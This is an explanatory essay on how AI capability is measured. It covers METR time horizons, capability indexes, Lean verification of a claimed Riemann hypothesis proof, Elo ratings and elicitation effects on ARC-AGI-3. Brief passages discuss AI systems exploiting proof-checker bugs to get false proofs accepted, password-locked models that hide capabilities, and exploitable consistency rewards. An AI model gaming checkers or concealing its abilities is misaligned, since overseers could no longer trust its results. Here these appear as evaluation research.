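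In the update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and people did better. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose these exercises because such judgment matters for automating AI research, where developers already use AI for much of the programming. One possible explanation for the contrast, from Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

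The result on evaluation design is strong evidence that these models can't yet do the job under METR's conditions. It is little help in judging how close they are, because a model whose designs were nearly good enough would get the same zero as one whose designs were hopeless. The philosophical exercise is more useful for tracking progress because it measures how far models fall below people.

Kinniment and colleagues model both the time horizon and their own capability index, the MCI. Indexes of this type were already familiar, mainly through Epoch AI.

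### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times. The method behind it is the one that Ho and colleagues published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts whole benchmarks on one scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, gives the formula:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

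C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from the item response formula. The slope α is large if a benchmark's scores climb from near zero to near the maximum over a narrow range of capability, and small if its tasks vary widely in difficulty.

Models that took more than one benchmark connect the benchmarks to each other. Take three models and two tests, and let both slopes be 1:

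| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | – | 73% |

If we set the older test's difficulty at 0, the old model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50% on that test. The middle model scored 88%, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the newer test, which puts its capability 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scored 73% on the newer test, which puts its capability 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart on one scale, although they never took the same test.

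An error in one score shifts every later estimate in this chain. If leaked answers had lifted the middle model's score on the older test from 73% to 88%, its true capability would be 1 instead of 2. The newer test's difficulty would then drop to 2 and the new model's capability to 3. The real index covers many models and overlapping benchmarks, and a program fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the scores at once, so a single bad score distorts the estimates much less. An error common to many models, such as widespread contamination of old benchmarks, would be harder to average out.

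The index's numbers are a matter of convention. Lewis notes that Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, only because it had changed the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off, since the index can include many more benchmarks than METR's suite, but a reader can't translate its points into anything outside the tests.

Analysts have tried to supply the translation by combining the two measures. In the November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index has gone with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index in a similar way to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates are an easy way around METR's shortage of long tasks. But they assume that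 a relation observed among weaker models also holds for stronger ones, and they include no new observation of a model attempting a 40-hour task.

Extrapolation with the index alone has similar weaknesses. Once a model scores close to 100% on every benchmark, its position on the scale depends on tiny differences in score. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.1 units of estimated capability, while a rise from 95% to 98% adds almost a whole unit. Errors in the answer key therefore distort the estimate most near the top. If a tenth of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that would have scored 98% on a clean test scores about 88%, and its estimated capability falls by nearly 2 units.

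Even if a model's position above all the tests is accurate, a forecaster must also know a new problem's difficulty to predict whether the model can solve it. Difficulty estimates come from the record of systems that succeeded or failed at similar tasks. If every system so far has failed, the data give only a lower bound on the difficulty, and the prediction could be anything from near-certain failure to an even chance or better. The extrapolation also assumes that the next tasks will be harder for the same reasons that today's hard tasks are hard. METR's judgment tasks are a reason to doubt this, since models that can do a week of checkable work fell short on them.

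### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Lewis goes further and argues that no existing measure can show how much better one system is than another. A statement such as "progress is speeding up" needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. In degrees Celsius, for example, going from 20 to 30 is the same increase as going from 70 to 80. Exam marks aren't like this. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but calling them 50% better would be absurd. According to Lewis, AI scores likewise rank systems fairly reliably but don't reliably show how far apart they are.

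The apparent pace of progress on the time horizon depends heavily on the choice of unit. METR's usual chart gives each doubling the same space, so progress looks steady. Lewis observes that if capability instead grew in proportion to the horizon itself, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. The same measurements fit both scales and give no reason to prefer either.

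The formula for Epoch's index contains explicit units, but they depend on the choice of curve. The logistic curve is a convention, and Lewis says other S-shaped curves fit the benchmark data just as well. One alternative is the cumulative form of the bell curve, which can be stretched so that a rise in score from 50% to 88% equals 2 units on both curves. A rise from 98% to 99.8% then equals about 2.3 units on the logistic curve and 1.4 on the other. The two curves barely differ in the middle of the range, so the choice matters most for the strongest systems.

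Benchmark designers aim for tests that separate the current models, so the tests change along with the systems they measure. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became only slightly harder and each covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The fitting procedure can in principle detect this through the slopes, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models. Lewis therefore thinks that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's horizons could be an artefact common to the two.

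Nguyen and Fithian's work partly answers this question, although they didn't write it for that purpose. They estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks take humans. A straight line in the logarithm of time fits well over most of the range, so a doubling of the horizon usually corresponds to a similar gain in the odds of success. But difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they allowed for this bend, their estimates predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

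This turns a general complaint into something evaluators can test and partly correct. It doesn't refute Lewis, because the estimated difficulties depend on the logistic curve. An evaluator who distrusts that curve has no independent scale to check it against.

The better reply is that many practical questions don't need equal units. If the logarithm of the horizon has risen in a straight line for years, a forecaster can extend the line to predict the next horizon, however the horizon relates to "true" capability. Someone deciding on safeguards mostly wants to know whether a system can carry out a particular dangerous task, and it helps to know which tasks of known human length the system already completes. Lewis's argument does undermine claims about acceleration, or about one release being a bigger leap than another.

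### Test horizons against real research work

Naam's objection is instead that METR's tasks might not resemble the jobs people care about, even if the scale were perfect. METR itself lists several differences between its tasks and ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* treats them as grounds for dismissing the chart almost entirely. A program must be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

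OpenAI has published figures for work without these simplifications. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete tasks for its researchers without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The company warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported.

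Naam uses these data and a similar chart by Google to calculate real-world horizons at 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For Google, he gets about 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from capability indexes are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

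The size of this gap depends partly on whose time one measures. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths measure its own specialists' time, 16 minutes could correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would be the most favourable case for METR's scale, and it would still leave about a threefold gap unexplained, down from 33-fold.

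The claim about slow growth depends on the success rate one picks. OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough version of METR's calculation if we treat the 2-to-4-hour band as a task of about 2.8 hours and the 4-to-8-hour band as one of about 5.7 hours. A line through the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and a line through the October figures gives about 2 hours and 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. On the same lines, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Each line is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents have become much better at long tasks but keep failing some share of short ones, perhaps because the ones they fail lack a clear goal or depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

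One could also answer Naam that unaided success in an office measures performance rather than capability. A researcher who gives an agent a hurried instruction may get less from it than it could deliver, so OpenAI's rates don't set a ceiling on what the agents can do. But the rates may also overstate success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

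The rates for different kinds of work suggest that length captures only part of what makes a real task hard. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, at 35% of requests to launch one, and at 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. They answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time but managed only 29% when building environments to train or evaluate models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The spread between kinds of work is over 50 percentage points, whereas October's rates for the two length bands differ by only 11. (Monitoring tasks may simply be shorter, which would account for some of this.)

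Other researchers have found the same weakness outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to build time horizons for video understanding, where human time predicted AI success poorly, and a later study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time does predict success well on METR's software tasks, so a horizon of a working week is good evidence about well-specified software work that a program can mark. Evaluators would first have to show that longer tasks are harder for AI systems before extending that horizon to a week of managing people or choosing a research direction.

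## How can an answer be graded when no human knows it?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so evaluators can sometimes grade work that none of them could have done. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry about polynomial functions that send each point in a space to a point in the same space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squashes the space around each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function always undoes the first. For instance, the function that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

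To refute the conjecture, one needs a single function that has a constant, non-zero determinant and sends two different points to the same place, because no function can separate them again. Mathematicians looked for one for decades. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the formula fits in a single post on X. A reader can check it by working out the determinant and putting the two points into the formula. (The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.)

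Proofs usually take far more work to check than counterexamples. Several mathematicians, some of them famous, claimed to have proved the Jacobian conjecture, and each time others found subtle errors. The reliability of a new answer's grade therefore depends on how well the answer was checked.

### Questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Simple rules, such as requiring a question to be at least two years old with many views and no answers at all, removed about 99% of these. GPT-4o then tried to answer each remaining question, and a second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, difficult, solvable in principle and objective. That left 7,685 questions, from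 which human reviewers picked the final 500. Most are scientific, but some ask for other information, such as the title of a science fiction book from part of its plot.

These questions have no answer key that could contain errors or leak into training data. But an unanswered question isn't necessarily unsolved. Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved one elsewhere, and some may have gone unanswered because the few people who knew the answer never saw them.

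Language models do the first round of grading. Nie and colleagues call these models validators, because they are meant to rule out wrong answers and can't establish that an answer is right. A validator may check the facts and logic of an answer, or work backwards from the answer to see whether it fits the question. It can judge the same answer several times, and the strictest versions accept it only if every judgment is favourable.

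To test whether models can judge other models' answers, the team gave them 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has recorded answers. As models became stronger, their accuracy in judging rose faster than their accuracy in answering. This is some evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one, though the exam's answer key has many errors. The two kinds of accuracy also have different baselines. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a validator that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time, even if it can't check any of them.

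The validators accepted the best model's answers to 15% of the study's 500 questions, or about 75. Some of those answers could be wrong, because the validators make mistakes. Suppose that a model answers 25 of the 500 questions correctly, and that the validators accept 80% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones. They would accept 20 correct answers and 57 wrong ones, so the pass rate would be about 15% but only about a quarter of the accepted answers would be right. That share would be lower on harder questions, because the model would give more wrong answers and even a small error rate would let many of them through. Nie and colleagues therefore send accepted answers to human experts, whose preliminary checks found some correct ones.

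First Proof, which a group of research mathematicians released in February 2026, used ten questions whose answers only the setters knew. The questions had come up in the setters' own research, and they had not published their proofs. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. No model could have seen the answers in training, and the graders had a correct proof of each one. But a valid proof can take a different route from the setter's, so an expert still has to read each attempt closely. OpenAI at first thought its model had probably solved the second problem, but changed its mind after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

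FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 problems and gives models a fixed budget for attempting them. Without a fixed budget, a model could solve more problems just by making more attempts, since a grader who can recognise a correct solution can ignore the failures. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will almost certainly fail on a single try, but it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A solution found on the hundredth try still counts, but a comparison between two models means little if one had a hundred times as many tries. A fixed list of problems also makes the failures visible, whereas a company that chooses its own problems can announce only the successes.

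Even with a fixed list, failures on unsolved problems are hard to interpret. A model may have failed because it is weak or because no known method can solve the problem.

### What Lean checks

Experts can also fail to fully verify a human proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only "99% sure" that it was correct. In 2003 Hales announced a project to have a computer check every step, and he finished it in 2014.

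This kind of checking is called formal verification, and many mathematicians now do it in a programming language called Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A large part of the software translates the code into very small logical steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, the author must show that if n = 2k, then n² = 2(2k²). The kernel accepts this only if it follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. It doesn't matter who proposed the step or why, or whether anybody understands the whole proof. A mistake in the translation does little harm, since the kernel checks the resulting steps.

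Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, shows what can go wrong. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the size of the formula's error depends on where the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The others are complex numbers, which have two parts, like the coordinates of a point on a map. The hypothesis says that the first part, called the real part, is exactly ½ for every one of these other zeros. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

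Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal version of the statement well before anyone had a proof. It is part of Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and in ordinary notation it reads:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition s ≠ 1 keeps the value Mathlib gives ζ(1) from affecting the theorem. ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary value. Only people who know both the mathematics and Lean will notice this sort of detail. If the last part required only that the real part lie between 0 and 1, Lean would accept a proof of a result mathematicians have known for over a century.

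### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. By his account, summarised in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November, and they reached the generalized version the next day. He published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

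Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November and declared full confidence in the proof of the classical hypothesis.

| Question | What the communities found |
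|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported file. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and both found an exact match. |
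| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks. He found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis itself as an assumption. He also tested whether he could derive other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis from the proof, which can reveal a faulty definition. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

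One independent checker took about 28 minutes to check the proof, and another took just over 3 minutes. The proof had taken about six weeks to produce, and nobody had found one in the more than 160 years before that.

The fourth question is needed because Lean has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report, and warned in the release notes that the bug also got past the tool that compares statements (Lean, 2026).

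Using several checkers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others. But in the July case a second checker, nanoda, had a different fault, and an attacker could have exploited both faults in the same false proof. Lean reports another case in which nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof. Checker bugs are a particular worry with AI systems, because a system that searches for anything the checker accepts may find a bug before it finds a proof.

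It's hard to see where a serious error in the Riemann proof could remain, because the checking was stronger than the number of checkers suggests. Two of the programs that accepted it have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks also ran on an exported file that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

A Lean certificate covers only the code, not any text published with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.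 A mathematician who studied the paper would therefore be studying an argument that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Correct but not yet understood

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not award the prize. The institute said its rules rest on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, had told the BBC that discussions were continuing and no decision had been made.

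International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a human-readable version of the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said he was excited but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He added that no human fully understands it yet.

Correctness matters most for measuring ability, and the institute's caution doesn't weaken the evidence. But understanding the proof would help show what else the system can do. If the proof contains a new method, that would suggest a wider ability than if it combines known methods at enormous length.

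### What the Riemann proof measures

The proof is a joint result, and it's hard to say how much of it to credit to Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that isn't available for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, by Alpöge's account, he replaced the technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the argument needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

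All of this comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, although his admission that he hasn't mastered the argument is unflattering to him. A better measurement would have the same model work with other mathematicians, or on its own, and see how far it got. Outsiders can't do this yet because Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic hasn't released. With the Jacobian counterexample, the model was already public, so anyone could try it on similar problems.

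We also don't know how many attempts failed. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that companies have been working on several famous problems at once, and cites estimates from a BBC report that they have spent tens of millions of dollars on computing for this. If a system had a 2% chance of solving each of 50 such problems, it would solve at least one about 64% of the time. The public would hear about the success and probably not about the 49 or so failures.

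These doubts affect how often we should expect such a result and how much help the system needs, but not whether it happened. Since capability is about what a system can do under the best conditions rather than typical ones, one verified success with expert guidance is evidence of high capability, at least for the system and its guide together. Placing that success on a scale is harder. Everyone who had tried the Riemann hypothesis before had failed, so there are no earlier successes from which to estimate its difficulty.

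### Contests between systems

In a game the rules decide who wins, so nobody needs to know the best move. Chess players have long used Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to turn results into a measure of strength. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a task and different units. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the game points, and one rated 400 above about 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is the expected score, and K is a constant, often 20. With K = 20, beating an equal opponent adds 10 rating points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower adds less than 2.

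Games let researchers measure systems well beyond the human level. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

We can't calculate the difference in strength from that result. Go games almost never end in a draw, so the chance of winning all 100 games is E_A to the 100th power:

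| Rating advantage | Chance of winning all 100 games |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.007% |
| 800 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 90% |
| 1,600 | 99% |

With 100 wins in a row, every increase in the assumed rating advantage makes the result a little more likely, so no finite value fits best. As with a perfect score on an easy test, the result supports only a lower bound. An advantage of less than about 600 points would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The problem is easy to miss because each further win adds fewer points to the rating, and the published number always looks definite. But if the wins went on forever, the rating would rise without limit.

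Evaluators can measure a game-playing system that beats every human by giving it a stronger opponent. AlphaGo Zero beat another version, AlphaGo Master, by only 89 games to 11, an advantage of about 360 Elo points. By playing a series of versions against each other, each a bit stronger than the last, evaluators can build a scale that reaches far beyond any human player, as long as the top player sometimes loses.

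Such a rating holds only for the opponents the system has met. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Human experts could also learn its strategy and use it to beat KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because it would have to place KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the new program, and the new program above KataGo.

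Outside games, it's often hard to find rules that settle who won. The outcome is fairly clear when one system attacks a computer network and another defends it. But comparing two research proposals requires a judge, and the resulting rating measures what convinces that judge.

### Consistency checks

If a system gives two contradictory answers, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this to test AI systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

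Sometimes the contradiction also shows the minimum size of the error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. Whatever the right probability is, the errors in the two forecasts add up to at least 20 percentage points.

But consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster who knows nothing about the law can pass this test by answering 50% to both questions. Testers can catch more errors by adding questions that are logically connected in other ways, though a system with consistent but false beliefs would pass those too.

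Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues later generated such questions automatically in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and compared the results with how events turned out. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A tester could therefore use consistency as an early hint about forecasts that won't resolve for years.

That correlation may not hold if developers train models to be consistent. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey training methods that need no human judgments, including some that reward a model when its repeated answers to a question agree. They warn that such rewards are more vulnerable to correlated errors and to exploitation. For example, suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. If it tries the question 25 times, the wrong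 answer will win a majority about 85% of the time. Training will then make that answer more common, so the model will become more consistent but less accurate.

### Choosing a research direction

Much important work has no reliable check. When a researcher chooses a problem to work on, the results may take years. Nobody finds out what the rejected options would have produced, and a good choice can still fail through bad luck.

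Expert opinion is the usual substitute for a known answer, and METR relied on it when its researchers scored evaluations that models had designed. It works less well when the system might be better than the experts. Many mathematicians had spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear way forward, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A panel asked in September 2026 to grade a plan to prove the hypothesis in six weeks by adapting Stepanov's method might well have given the plan a low mark. Yang and colleagues note that when tasks are as hard as experts can handle, or harder, the graders may themselves need a model's help to find errors. The grade then depends partly on another system whose judgment also needs checking.

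This gap matters more as systems get better at work that can be checked. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing new mathematics may stop being a significant bottleneck for mathematicians. People or systems would still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. The Riemann proof is weak evidence about whether Claude can do that, since Alpöge says he chose the direction.

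Evaluators could test such judgment directly by letting a system choose some projects and experienced researchers choose others, and then having equally able teams carry them all out. If 10% of the researchers' choices succeeded and 15% of the system's did, evaluators would need nearly 700 projects on each side for a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to wait for the projects to finish, and by then the system would probably be out of date.

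## How much ability does a test miss because of how it is run?

A system can fail a sound, well-graded problem that it is able to solve, perhaps because the instructions were confusing, the software around it lost its notes halfway through, or it had only one try. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its capability, provided that it didn't guess, cheat or see the answers beforehand. Working to raise that bound is called elicitation.

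In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) credit a model with a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do the task well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

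Testers can also change the tools, the harness, the length of the model's reasoning and the number of tries, or train the model further. Each change may reveal an ability the model already had or give it a new one.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people needed, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model solved half the games.

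In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting part of it. With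 these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its own models, but ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tried both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

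| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helped Astra with the Standard harness, although it did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were cheaper at every reasoning setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and were 3.66 times faster.

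ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they have different uses. The 62.7% is the right one for comparing different companies' models, since they all get the same minimal interface. The 99.9% shows how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Capability means performance under the best conditions, so 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability at these games, though it is so close to the maximum score that it is only a lower bound on that capability.

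Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the lower score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this too. Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points came from changing the model and 37 from changing the harness.

By Greenblatt and colleagues' rule, the adapter raises the score by revealing an ability the model already has. It gives the model no information about the games and only returns the model's own earlier reasoning, which human players also keep between moves. However, ARC Prize thinks that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

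It is harder to decide how to count results that depend on tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. That is right for comparing the model with people, but the combined performance is the relevant measure of what the model could do once released, since users would give it tools.

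### Repeated tries

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it fails each try with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This is where the earlier figure of 63% for a 1% chance and 100 tries comes from, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

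| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to a single problem, and it can mislead if p is an average over many. Suppose a model averages 1% because it has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With 100 tries per problem, it would solve about 43% of all the problems, and it could never solve more than 50% however many tries it had.

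Success in one try out of 100 is a useful ability if something can pick out the right answer. A programmer can run each proposed repair against a set of tests, and a mathematician can check each proposed proof with the proof checker Lean. The 99 failures then waste only time and computing power. But someone who asks a model for medical advice and gets 100 different answers, one of them right, is hardly better off. Failures can also do harm in themselves. If a failed attack on a computer network alerts the defenders, the success rate on the first try matters most.

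Repeated tries also reward guessing. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time.

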